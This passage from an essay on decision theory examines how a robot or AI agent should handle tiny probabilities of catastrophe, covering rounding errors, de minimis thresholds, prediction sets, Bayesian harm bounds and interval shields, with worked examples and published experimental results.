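Programmers can avoid this by adding logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. The two totals are then about −816 and −837, which a computer stores easily, and the difference shows that a shaft is far more likely. A shield that tracks only the support doesn't have this problem, because it never multiplies probabilities.

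In the bell curve example, where the robot may drive would depend on rounding and on the programmer's choice of formula. At 3 metres from the shaft, the computer can still store the probability of falling in. At 4 metres it stores zero, so the sign-only rule allows the route. If the program instead calculates this probability by subtracting the probability of staying safe from 1, it gets zero from about 83 centimetres outwards.

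Rounding can also make an impossible harm look possible. Suppose an action has three outcomes, all safe, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A program that adds them in that order and subtracts the total from 1 gets about 10⁻¹⁶ for the probability of anything else. If it adds them in reverse order, it gets exactly zero. An error this small would rarely matter if the penalty for harm were finite, but with an infinite penalty it determines whether the robot can act.

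### What if the model is wrong?

Even a correct calculation gives the probability of harm only on the assumption that the model behind it is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to make of a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the report's argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

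The report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, one chance in 1,000 of the catastrophe. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶

The probability of the catastrophe is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong. If the catastrophe were impossible according to the report, P(X | A) would be zero, but P(X) would still be about one in a million.

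One chance in 1,000 of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

Some of the worst errors come from leaving a possibility out. In 1954, American scientists expected a nuclear device called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had left the contribution of lithium-7, one of the device's ingredients, out of their model. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from the rate at which it loses heat. He didn't know about radioactivity, which produces more heat inside the planet, so he couldn't have given it any probability. Similarly, a shield can guarantee safety only against hazards that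 its designer put in the graph.

Ord and colleagues' main example is the fear that particle accelerators could destroy the Earth, perhaps by producing a form of matter that converts everything it touches. An influential safety analysis for an accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York, put the probability below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument would be 0.3 per cent, over a million times the analysis's upper bound on the probability of disaster.

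The reassurance did have a flaw, because it relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth is still here. After the accelerator had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected estimate was even lower, less than one in a trillion per year. The robot's records could be biased in the same way. If a thousand robots go out and only the survivors report back, no record will include a fatal accident, however dangerous the passages are.

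*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on a later safety study for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose the argument for such a figure has only one chance in a million of being wrong and, if it is wrong, the chance of disaster is one in a billion. The overall probability is then 10⁻¹⁵, which is 10²⁵ times higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

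Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw is more likely to mean that the report understates the risk than overstates it, because the estimate is already close to zero and almost any other value would be higher. They add that even if there is a 90 per cent chance that their own argument is mistaken and people should take such reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate should still rise to about one in 10 million.

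Engineers can reduce the chance of a flaw by finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million. The Large Hadron Collider study used three arguments about black holes, each of which would matter only if the ones before it failed. More arguments can make the remaining risk small enough to accept when the possible harm is finite, but they can't make it zero.

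Ord and colleagues discuss the worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They answer that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the expected losses cancel. This answer works for a finite loss, because a tiny difference between the two probabilities makes only a tiny difference to the expected loss. With an infinite loss, the slightest difference would determine the choice, as it did with the cake and the ice cream.

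## Should very small probabilities be treated as zero?

The robot can rarely bring the probability of a shaft to exactly zero, so a designer who wants to keep the sign-only rule may have to relax what counts as zero. The designer picks a small threshold, e, and the robot treats any probability below e as zero. It then avoids every action whose probability of catastrophe is still positive. Philosophers call this rounding down, or discounting small probabilities.

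When e is one in a million, the robot can move again. Starting from a prior of 0.5, it can enter the passage after eight clear readings in a row. It can drive half a metre from an open shaft, where its chance of straying in is 3 × 10⁻⁷, but not 0.3 metres from it. It can start using tiled passages once it has about a million clean records.

People seem to treat some very small probabilities as zero. Martin Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, considers someone who thinks that no number of headaches is as bad as one death. If every headache is equally bad, expected utility theory can represent this view only by treating death as infinitely bad. But then the person could never drive to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, because the drive might kill someone. If they treat that small risk as zero, they can make the trip and still refuse to kill anyone to prevent headaches.

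### From Nicolaus Bernoulli to food additives

Daniel Bernoulli's cousin Nicolaus, who introduced the St Petersburg game, proposed rounding down as a solution to it in 1714. He wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even if they add a great deal to the expectation. If the prize starts at $2 and doubles with each toss, every possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected prize. A player who ignores anything less likely than one in a million counts only games of up to 19 tosses and values the game at about $19.

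*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) collects the thresholds below which later writers proposed ignoring a probability. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon proposed one in 10,000 because that was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which reasonable people ignore. The Marquis de Condorcet proposed one in 144,768, which was the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day. He thought nobody would worry about that difference.

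Monton (2019) revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* and called it Nicolausian discounting. He argues that we should ignore very small probabilities whatever the utilities, because we live only once and chasing tiny chances will probably make that life go badly. He would pay $50 to play the St Petersburg game, which implies a threshold of about one in two quadrillion, roughly 200 billion times lower than Buffon's. Nicholas Smith defends the weaker view that people may round very small probabilities down to zero but don't have to.

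Regulators also ignore some very small risks, which they call *de minimis*, after a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, gives many American examples. The Environmental Protection Agency has used an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as a cutoff for air pollutants and waste sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goal for people living near a reactor amounts to a yearly risk of sudden death of about one in two million.

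The Delaney Clause, an American law from 1958, comes close to the sign-only rule. It forbids food additives found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. For carcinogenic additives exempt from the clause, the Food and Drug Administration has used a cutoff of one in a million. Some cutoffs, like the robot's, ban anything above them, while others only require a closer look, such as a comparison of costs and benefits.

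### A fixed level ignores the stakes

The threshold p* = c/L falls as the harm gets worse, but e stays where the designer put it. The two rules therefore disagree whenever p lies between e and p*. Here are two cases with c at 10 and e at one in a million:

| Cost of the hazard, L | p* | Actual p | Rounding down | Maximising expected utility | Average loss from rounding down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
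| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | Detour | Enter | 9 |
| One billion | 0.00000001 | 0.0000001 | Enter | Detour | 90 |

In the first case the robot gives up 10 to avoid an expected loss of 1. In the second it accepts an expected loss of 100 to keep 10.

The rules agree at every p only if L equals c/e, which is 10 million here. By choosing e, the designer in effect assigns the hazard a finite loss that changes with the cost of the detour. If the detour cost 10,000, the robot would behave as though the loss from the hazard were 10 billion.

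The rule also makes the robot's choices change abruptly at e. The robot will accept any finite loss to avoid a risk just above one in a million, but no loss to avoid one just below it. Kosonen objects that much of the original problem remains, because letting a risk slightly above e outweigh everything else seems no more reasonable than letting a slightly smaller one do so.

*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) reviews several attempts to set the threshold e less arbitrarily. One is to ignore risks no larger than those that occur naturally, but some natural risks, such as radon gas, are worth avoiding. Another is to ignore risks whose victims nobody could detect. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objected to this by comparing substances that each kill five in every 1,000 people exposed. If one causes a disease that otherwise hardly ever kills anyone, doctors can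 identify all five victims. If another causes a disease that would have killed 100 of the 1,000 anyway, the five extra deaths can't be distinguished from random variation, even though the substance has killed just as many people.

A third proposal, by the risk analyst Joseph Fiksel, is to ignore a risk if its expected loss, pL, is small enough. This accounts for the stakes, and with c as the cutoff it gives the same choice as p*. But it doesn't fix the sign-only rule, because if L is infinite, the expected loss is infinite at every positive p.

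### One hazard or several?

Whether a probability falls below e can depend on how the agent describes the outcomes. In one of Smith's examples, a homeowner wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 houses in the area has asbestos in its walls. Half of these houses have blue asbestos and half have brown, and both kinds are equally harmful. The homeowner ignores anything less likely than one in 15,000. If "asbestos dust" is one outcome, its probability is one in 10,000, so the homeowner must consider it. If blue dust and brown dust are separate outcomes, each has a probability of one in 20,000, so the homeowner ignores both and drills.

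Describing every outcome in as much detail as possible makes the problem worse. The drill could release millions of slightly different mixtures of plaster, wood and concrete, each with a probability low enough to be treated as zero. The homeowner would then have to ignore every possible result of drilling, leaving no outcomes to use in the calculation.

An agent can avoid the asbestos problem by treating equally bad outcomes as a single outcome. This suits the sign-only rule, because all catastrophes are equally and infinitely bad. The robot should add up the probabilities of every way it could be destroyed before comparing the total with e.

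Treating probabilities below a threshold as zero works less well for harms that vary in severity, since a thousand slightly different injuries could each fall below the threshold. The agent can deal with this by considering the probability of an injury at least as bad as a given one. But Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any procedure for deciding which unlikely outcomes to count either lets tiny probabilities dominate some choices again or leads to circular preferences.

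### A million small risks

Suppose e is one in 100,000 and each trip through a passage carries an independent risk of one in a million. The robot ignores the risk every time. Over a million trips, its probability of being destroyed is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

Repeated risks at Buffon's level of one in 10,000 add up to a serious risk much sooner. Someone who faced that chance of death every day for ten years would have about a 31 per cent chance of dying.

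The same thing can happen when many people each make one decision. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* discusses an asteroid that will end all life on Earth unless someone knocks it off course. A billion people could each buy a missile with a one in a billion chance of hitting it. If they all ignore probabilities below one in 100 million, nobody buys one and everyone dies. If they all fire, the chance that at least one missile hits is again about 0.63.

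Regulators face this problem whenever they assess risks person by person. If 300 million people each had an added cancer risk of one in a million, about 300 of them would get cancer, although each person's risk would count as negligible. (Real cutoffs often apply to the most exposed people, so the actual number would be lower.)

### Rounding down over a whole policy

Monton and Nicholas Smith reply that an agent should evaluate similar choices together. The robot would then compare e with the total risk of its policy. In practice this limits the robot's total risk, and the robot can reserve the risk it is allowed for the trips on which a detour would be worst.

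This answers the objection for a robot whose designer knows how many trips it will make and whether the risks are independent. If the robot has no fixed lifetime, any constant risk eventually adds up to more than e.

Lundgren and Stefánsson think most decision-makers are in a worse position. As with the farm chemicals, a regulator would have to add up the risks of everything that people might introduce later. They conclude that the *de minimis* principle either ignores near-certain deaths or requires a calculation that nobody can do. This also weakens the main practical argument for such cutoffs, that they save time and effort, because a regulator would first have to add up every risk. Adler argues that cutoffs have no other possible justification, since an ideal regulator would have no use for them.

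Kosonen points out another odd result of evaluating choices together. If only one person has a missile to fire at an asteroid, its chance of success is negligible and that person shouldn't fire it. If a billion strangers have missiles too, the first person should fire, even though the first person's missile is no more likely to hit.

A robot that rounds probabilities below e down to zero can also make a plan and then abandon it. Suppose e is one in a million, and a gate is open one day in ten. When the gate is open, the robot can take either the passage behind it, which has a 0.000005 chance of destroying the robot, or a safe detour that lowers its payoff by 10. When the gate is closed, the robot has no trip to make. In the morning, before the robot knows whether the gate is open, planning to use the passage carries an overall risk of 0.0000005. This is below e, so the robot ignores it and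 plans to use the passage. If it then finds the gate open, the risk is 0.000005, which is above e, so it takes the detour.

In the morning, the robot expects to lose 1 on average from this change of mind, so it should be willing to pay 0.5 to have someone block the detour. It would then pay for something it could have had for free by sticking to its plan. Kosonen shows that even the most careful versions of rounding down leave an agent open to this kind of exploitation unless it can commit to a plan.

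### When the worse option wins

Dominance is the principle that an agent should prefer an option that is never worse than another and sometimes better. Suppose two routes are the same except that one has a one in two million chance of destroying the robot and the other has none. If the robot treats probabilities below a threshold e of one in a million as zero, it has no preference between the routes, which violates dominance.

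One fix is to use the true probabilities to break ties. Rethink Priorities objects that if the agent still has those probabilities and considers them relevant, it has no clear reason to ignore them in the main decision.

Breaking ties also isn't enough. Kosonen has an example with cash prizes, which we can adapt to the robot. A machine picks a number from 1 to 100 at random, and the number determines what happens on each route:

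| Number | First route | Second route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | Lose 10 | Lose 10 |
| 50 | Lose 10 | Destroyed |
| 51 | Destroyed | Destroyed |
| 52 to 100 | Lose nothing | Lose nothing |

The first route is never worse, and it is far better if the number is 50. To keep the arithmetic simple, let e be 0.03. The robot then ignores destruction on both routes and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again. The average losses are

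First route: 10 × 0.50 / 0.99 ≈ 5.05

Second route: 10 × 0.49 / 0.98 = 5.00

The robot takes the second route. At number 50, that route leads to destruction instead of a loss of 10. Because the robot ignores destruction, the extra danger makes the route look better.

One version of the rule, tail discounting, avoids this. The agent lists the outcomes from worst to best and removes a probability of e from each end. In this example, it removes all the cases of destruction, enough of the losses of 10 to bring the total to 0.03, and 0.03 of the cases in which nothing happens. Both routes then have an average loss of about 5.1. Kosonen breaks such ties by comparing full expected utilities, which doesn't help if destruction has a utility of −∞, because both routes then have an expected utility of −∞. The robot can instead choose the route with the lower probability of destruction, which is the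 first.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that ignoring a possibility distorts other decisions that depend on it. A robot that has rounded the probability of a shaft down to zero would pay nothing for a rope that could save it from a fall, even if the rope were almost free.

### Do very small estimates carry any information?

The arguments so far apply even if the agent knows the small probabilities exactly. Hayley Clatterbuck, who wrote the Rethink Priorities piece, thinks the case for rounding down is stronger when the agent doesn't. The chance that a fair coin lands heads 50 times in a row is tiny, but the agent can calculate it exactly. Suppose instead that a stranger asks for your wallet and promises you a billion dollars tomorrow. You might put the chance of getting the money at one in a billion, but you have no more evidence for that figure than for one ten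 times higher or lower.

Clatterbuck argues that an agent may sometimes treat a probability of one in a billion as the same as zero if the evidence is too imprecise to tell them apart. Clatterbuck compares evidence to a ruler marked only in centimetres, which can show that a board is about 10.5 centimetres wide but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. Similarly, a weather forecaster may be able to tell a 10 per cent chance of rain from a 30 per cent chance, but perhaps not 11 per cent from 12.

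Monton makes a related point about the stranger. If you keep your wallet, a second stranger might offer two billion dollars for it. To maximise expected value, you would have to judge whether this is more than half as likely as the first stranger paying up. Nobody can judge that so precisely, and you would also have to consider countless other remote possibilities.

On this view, the evidence helps determine e, so e is less arbitrary than Buffon's or Monton's threshold. It can be very low for radioactive decay, which physicists measure precisely, and much higher for predictions about the next century. The agent still has to decide how weak the evidence must be before it rounds down. But it only needs to believe that it can't calculate expected utility reliably below e, even if expected utility still matters there.

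The epistemic defence also gives no reason to ignore small risks that are well understood. If tests show that each missile fired at an asteroid has a one in a billion chance of success, people should count that chance. In a similar case from Smith, someone draws a ticket from an enormous barrel and will put an innocent person to death if it is the one marked ticket. Most people who would drive to the pharmacy for painkillers would refuse to run this lottery to get them, even if it were less likely than the drive to kill anyone. Under the epistemic defence, the lottery's risk counts because the number of tickets fixes it exactly. But accident records also give a fairly good estimate of the risk of driving, so the defence doesn't explain why people ignore that risk.

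Smith's explanation is that a death on the road would require something abnormal, such as brake failure, whereas drawing the marked ticket is as normal as drawing any other. Smith therefore proposes ignoring outcomes that are abnormal enough, however probable they are. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue against this version too in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023).

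Clatterbuck sees a difficulty with the epistemic defence when only one of the two possible errors would be catastrophic. Suppose the evidence shows only that a missile's chance of stopping an asteroid is between zero and one in 900 million. Zero is no better supported than the higher figure, and underestimating the chance is much more dangerous than overestimating it. Clatterbuck answers that the agent may act on any figure in the range and here has good reason to choose a high one.

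The robot at the passage is in the same position. If it wrongly rounds the probability of a shaft down to zero, it may be destroyed, and if it wrongly rounds up, it loses 10. Weak evidence therefore gives it no reason to round down. If destruction is infinitely bad, the robot will take the detour whenever any probability in the range is positive. So the epistemic defence gives little support to rounding down in the problem the sign-only rule was meant to solve, where one option is risky and the other is safe.

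The case for treating very small probabilities as zero is stronger when every option might cause a catastrophe in ways that nobody can estimate. Not buying the missile could lead to disaster, but so could buying it, because a terrorist might steal it and use it to steer a harmless asteroid towards the Earth. The sign-only rule can't choose between two options that both carry some risk. If the agent can only guess at the probabilities of the remote dangers on each side, it can round them all down to zero and decide using what it does know, such as the price of the missile.

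## What can replace an exact posterior when the probability of harm is poorly known?

An agent that can't give a single probability of harm may still be able to give a range. Suppose a hazard would mean a loss of 100,000 for the robot and the detour a loss of 10, so that p*, the probability above which the detour is better, is 0.0001. The robot needs a better estimate only if its range includes values on both sides of p*.

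If p is between 0.001 and 0.05, the expected loss from entering is between 100 and 5,000, and the robot should take the detour. If p is between zero and 0.00002, the expected loss is at most 2, and the robot should enter. In both cases the whole interval lies on one side of p*, so a more precise figure wouldn't change the choice.

If p is between 0.00002 and 0.0005, the expected loss from entering is between 2 and 50. The detour has a loss of 10, so the interval doesn't determine which option has the lower expected loss.

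The robot can look for more evidence, and here one reading from its usual sensor is enough to put the whole interval on one side of p*. A "clear" reading divides the odds of a hazard by about 5.7, giving an interval from 0.0000035 to 0.000088. A "hazard" reading multiplies the odds by 5.7, giving an interval from 0.00011 to 0.0028. In both cases, the upper end is still about 25 times the lower end. With records alone, the robot would need about 30,000 clean trials to bring the upper bound down to 0.0001, by the rule of three.

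If the robot has no sensor, it can act on the highest probability of harm in the interval. At 0.0005, the expected loss from entering is 50, so it should take the detour.

It could also try to minimise its largest possible regret, meaning the difference between its expected loss and that of the best action for the true p. The expected loss from entering could be up to 40 higher than from the detour, while the expected loss from the detour could be up to 8 higher than from entering, so it should again take the detour. If the upper end of the interval were 0.00015, it should still take the detour under the worst-case rule, because the expected loss from entering could be as high as 15, compared with 10 for the detour. But the largest regret would now be 5 for entering and 8 for the detour, so under the regret rule it should enter.

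If L is infinite, p* is zero, so an interval that starts at zero never settles the choice, however narrow it is. Both rules then require the detour.

### Worst-case expected utility

The worst-case rule also works when the agent is unsure about many probabilities at once. Let 𝒫 be the set of probability distributions that the agent considers plausible. The worst-case expected utility of an action a is

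V(a) = min over P in 𝒫 of [ sum over states s of P(s) × u(s, a) ]

and the agent takes the action with the highest V. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, calls 𝒫 a credal set and recommends this rule when an agent has too little data to pick out one posterior.

For the robot at the passage, the worst distribution in 𝒫 is the one with the highest p. The robot can therefore use the ordinary threshold rule with the upper end of its interval in place of p. It ignores the lower end, so it makes the same choice whether p is between zero and 0.0005 or between 0.00049 and 0.0005.

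When every option is risky, the rule compares the upper ends of the options' probability ranges. Suppose the detour could also destroy the robot, with a probability between 0.0001 and 0.001, and the passage could destroy it with a probability between 0.0004 and 0.0006. The robot should take the passage because 0.0006 is less than 0.001, although the detour may well be safer.

How cautious the rule is depends on how many distributions 𝒫 contains. If it contains only one, the agent maximises expected utility. If the agent knows only which states are possible, 𝒫 contains every distribution over those states, including one that makes the hazard certain. The robot should then take the detour whenever a hazard is possible and L is greater than c. The worst-case rule therefore reduces to the sign-only rule when the agent knows only which probabilities are positive.

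### Prediction sets

An agent can also work with a short list of states, called a prediction set, instead of a range of probabilities. The set must contain the true state with probability at least 1 − α, where the designer chooses α. If α is 0.05, the set must contain the true state at least 95 per cent of the time.

Simeone shows that an agent needs only a prediction set to maximise the utility it can guarantee with probability 1 − α. An action's guaranteed utility, also known as its value at risk, is the highest level its utility reaches with at least that probability.

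Suppose a prediction set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α, and an agent chooses the action whose worst outcome within the set is best. If that worst outcome has utility m, the action yields at least m with probability at least 1 − α.

If an action guarantees some utility v, then by definition the states in which it yields at least v have a total probability of at least 1 − α. These states therefore form a prediction set, and the action's worst outcome within that set is at least v. So the worst-case rule can achieve the best possible guarantee with a suitable prediction set.

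Suppose the robot's passage could be clear, full of rubble or home to a shaft:

| State of the passage | Probability | Loss from entering | Loss from the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90 | 0 | 10 |
| Rubble | 0.09 | 30 | 10 |
| Shaft | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 |

If α is 0.05, the smallest prediction set contains "clear" and "rubble". The robot could then lose 30 by entering, so it should take the detour. If α is 0.1, the set contains only "clear", and the robot should enter because it has a 90 per cent chance of losing nothing.

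The set has to be well chosen. With α at 0.1, "clear" and "rubble" together still form a valid prediction set, but a robot that used it would take the detour, and the lowest loss it could guarantee would be 10.

Simeone's result still depends on probabilities, because whoever chooses the best set has to know the posterior. Conformal prediction avoids this by building the sets from past cases with known answers. Its guarantee requires new cases to resemble the old ones, and it usually holds only on average over all observations. An average guarantee can be useless for rare hazards. If one passage in 100 has a shaft, a program that always predicts "clear" is right 99 per cent of the time but misses every shaft.

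### How a prediction set differs from the support

The support leaves out only states with probability zero, while a prediction set can leave out any states whose total probability is at most α. If α is zero, the prediction set must include the whole support, and the worst-case rule becomes the sign-only rule.

If α is positive, the agent may ignore a catastrophe, just as it does when it rounds small probabilities down to zero. With α at 0.1, the robot above enters the passage even though the expected loss there is 12.7, compared with 10 for the detour. It would still enter if the loss from the shaft were a billion. This is reasonable for an agent that cares only about what happens 90 per cent of the time, but few people would want a robot to ignore the risk of its own destruction.

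Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, correct this by counting the states outside the set as well. They consider every distribution that gives the set a probability of at least 1 − α and prove that the worst-case expected loss of an action is

worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

The worst distribution puts the maximum allowed probability, α, on the worst state outside the set and the rest on the worst state inside, unless the worst loss outside is smaller than the worst loss inside. In that case, it puts all the probability on the worst state inside.

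Suppose the prediction set contains only "clear". The worst loss from entering is 0 if the set is right and L if it is wrong, so the worst-case expected loss is αL. The robot should enter if αL is less than c. The chance α that the set is wrong must therefore be below c/L, which is the same threshold p* as before. With L at 100,000 and c at 10, a 95 per cent prediction set is far too unreliable. The robot would need one that is right more than 99.99 per cent of the time, or one that is never wrong if L were infinite.

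### A test on driving decisions

Wang and Dobriban tested their rule on a simplified driving problem, using an off-the-shelf object detector and photographs from a large set of road scenes. For each photograph, the agent had to decide whether to keep going, turn left, turn right or stop, without knowing for certain whether something was close ahead or a vehicle was close on either side.

The penalty was 60 for a collision, 6 for stopping if the road ahead was free, and 2 for stopping if it was blocked. The penalty for a turn was 3, plus 2 if the turn was unnecessary.

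Suppose the states in the prediction set differ on whether something is ahead, but both sides are free in all of them. Within the set, the largest possible loss is 60 for keeping going, 6 for stopping and 5 for turning left. An agent that considered only these states would turn left. Wang and Dobriban's rule also allows for a chance of up to α that there is a vehicle on the left, which raises the worst-case expected loss of turning to 5 + 60α. If α is above 1/60, or about 0.017, the agent should stop.

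The paper's full method matched or beat the alternatives on average loss at every α tested. When both rules used the same standard prediction sets, the paper's rule gave lower losses once α reached 0.03. The full method also chose actions that led to a collision less often than an earlier method that considered only the worst case inside the prediction set.

They found a similar pattern with chest X-rays, where the agent chose between no action, antibiotics, quarantine and more tests. With moderate penalties for mistakes, the two methods had similar worst-case losses. When the researchers made the penalties for severe mistakes ten times as large, the earlier method's losses rose sharply as α grew, while the new method almost eliminated severe mistakes.

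These are fairly mild catastrophes. The penalty for a collision was only ten times the penalty for an unnecessary stop, so the agent should stop when the probability of something ahead is above about 9 per cent. The experiment doesn't test how well the method works when the threshold is 0.01 per cent.

### When the agent doesn't know which theory is right

The robot may have several theories about how the building works, each with its own probability of harm, instead of the single model with uncertain numbers considered so far. Suppose one theory has a posterior of 0.99 and implies the passage is perfectly safe. Another has a posterior of 0.01 and implies entering has a 0.005 chance of destroying the robot. The average probability of harm is 0.00005, which is below a p* of 0.0001, so the robot should enter if it trusts these posteriors. But if the second theory is true, the risk is 50 times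 the threshold.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true theory when the agent doesn't know which of its candidate theories is true. Using the highest estimate from any candidate would always be safe, but that estimate might come from a theory much less plausible than the others.

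The first bound applies when the observations are independent and come from the same source. The agent multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory, and picks the theory with the highest product. After enough observations, the true probability of harm is no higher than the probability of harm under this cautious theory.

With enough data, the true theory almost surely ends up with the highest posterior. The cautious theory's posterior is then no higher than the true theory's, but its product of posterior and probability of harm is at least as high, so its probability of harm must be at least as high too. The result doesn't specify how much data is enough.

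The second bound allows for observations that depend on one another, as they do when the agent's own actions affect what it sees. The agent ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory on its list if the theory's posterior is at least a fraction k of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If

k < δ × (prior of the true theory)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

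P(harm under the true theory) ≤ highest P(harm) under any theory on the list

This works because, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never drops below δ times its prior. That bound is more than k, and the combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1, so in that case the true theory always stays on the list.

In the example with two theories, if k is 0.001, the second theory stays on the list and the bound is 0.005, so the robot should take the detour. If k is 0.05, the second theory drops off the list and the bound is zero, so the robot should enter.

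### The true theory needs a positive prior

If the agent gives the true theory a prior of zero, no value of k satisfies the condition. The bound then offers no protection against a mechanism that nobody thought of, such as the lithium-7 reaction in the Castle Bravo test. To choose k, the designer also needs some idea of the true theory's prior.

The list can become very long. If the true theory's prior is 0.001 and δ is 0.01, k has to be below 0.00001. Every theory with a posterior of at least 0.00001 then stays on the list, and any one of them can block an action by assigning it a high probability of harm.

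A δ of 0.01 may also be too large for an agent whose threshold p* is 0.0001, because it allows up to a 1 per cent chance that the bound fails, which is 100 times the threshold. Harm won't necessarily follow if the bound fails, but an agent with such a low threshold can't ignore the possibility. A smaller δ means a smaller k and an even longer list.

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a game with ten levers. Each lever has a list of ten features, and a hidden pattern determines which features add to the reward. The agent starts by giving all 1,024 possible patterns the same probability. An episode lasts up to 25 rounds, but any reward above a set level causes an explosion that ends it, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous.

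A guardrail checked each lever before the agent could pull it and blocked the lever if its estimated risk was too high. Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail blocked almost everything when k was close to zero, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When k was close to 1, the agent died often. At values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged the risk over all the theories.

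With 1,024 equally probable patterns, the guarantee applied only if k was below about 0.001. It therefore didn't cover the middle values of k, where the agent could do something useful. At high values of k, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of levers that had a 50% chance of exploding.

If a guardrail allows a 10 per cent risk of death in every round, an agent that takes that risk 25 times has a 93 per cent chance of dying, even if the guardrail calculates the risk from the true pattern.

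Bengio and colleagues leave open how to stop their bounds from making an agent far too cautious. They suggest using a mentor, as in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). The agent in that paper lists its most probable models of the world until they cover a set share of its posterior, such as 95 per cent. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case expected reward among those models. If a mentor seems likely to do much better, the agent may let the mentor choose.

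Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero. They also show that a designer can make the agent pessimistic enough that, with a probability as high as the designer likes, it never causes a given kind of event for the first time, even if the designer hasn't described the event. But these results also require a positive prior for the true model, and the idealised agent would take far too much computation to build.

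### Shields that use intervals

The shields discussed earlier use only a graph of possible transitions, so they can treat a one-in-10,000 chance of being in a state the same as an even chance. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* keeps the probabilities but allows for errors in them. It assumes that engineers know how the machine moves but have to estimate from labelled examples how often its camera misreads each state.

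The shield gives each error rate a confidence interval and tracks every posterior that the intervals allow. It permits an action only if the action's probability of being safe exceeds a set level under all those posteriors.

One of the paper's examples fits the robot at the passage. Suppose the probability that the passage is clear is between 0.4 and 0.6. The sensor reads "clear" with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 if it is clear, and between 0.2 and 0.4 if it is not. After a "clear" reading, the lowest possible posterior is

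0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and the highest is about 0.87. The shield lets the robot enter if the required level is 0.5 but not if it is 0.6.

The researchers tried this on four simulated problems, with 200 runs for each setting. In TaxiNet, a taxiing aircraft has to follow the centre line of a runway using a camera. In Obstacle, an agent crosses a grid but can distinguish only three kinds of observation. A run failed if the agent broke the safety requirement, and it got stuck if the shield blocked every action. The table gives the results when the researchers set each shield to minimise failures:

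| Shield | TaxiNet, failed | TaxiNet, stuck | Obstacle, failed | Obstacle, stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One best estimate of each error rate | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| Intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |
| Intervals, with only a sample of the posteriors | 26.5% | 26.5% | 8% | 86% |

The interval shield had the fewest failures of the three, but in Obstacle only 14 per cent of its runs finished safely, compared with 32 per cent for the shield that used best estimates. A shield based on supports was even less practical. It blocked almost every TaxiNet run from the start and got stuck in 98 or 99 per cent of Obstacle runs.

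A shield based on prediction sets had a similar problem in a separate TaxiNet test. At its safest setting, it failed in 12.5 per cent of runs and got stuck in 85.5 per cent. At a less strict setting, a quarter of runs finished safely, and nearly all the rest failed.

In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, the observations nearly identify the state, and at least 97 per cent of runs finished safely with every shield that could be used. The full interval shield was too slow for CartPole and for Refuel, where the agent manages its fuel. Shields that used best estimates or supports made decisions in microseconds, while the interval shield was two to five orders of magnitude slower.

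The formal guarantee was also weak. If each action is safe with probability at least 0.95, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps is only 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. In TaxiNet, 66 per cent of runs at that setting avoided failure. To guarantee a total risk below 0.0001 over 20 steps, the shield would have to allow only actions that are safe with probability of about 0.999995 or higher.

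### What a shield loses when it permits some risk

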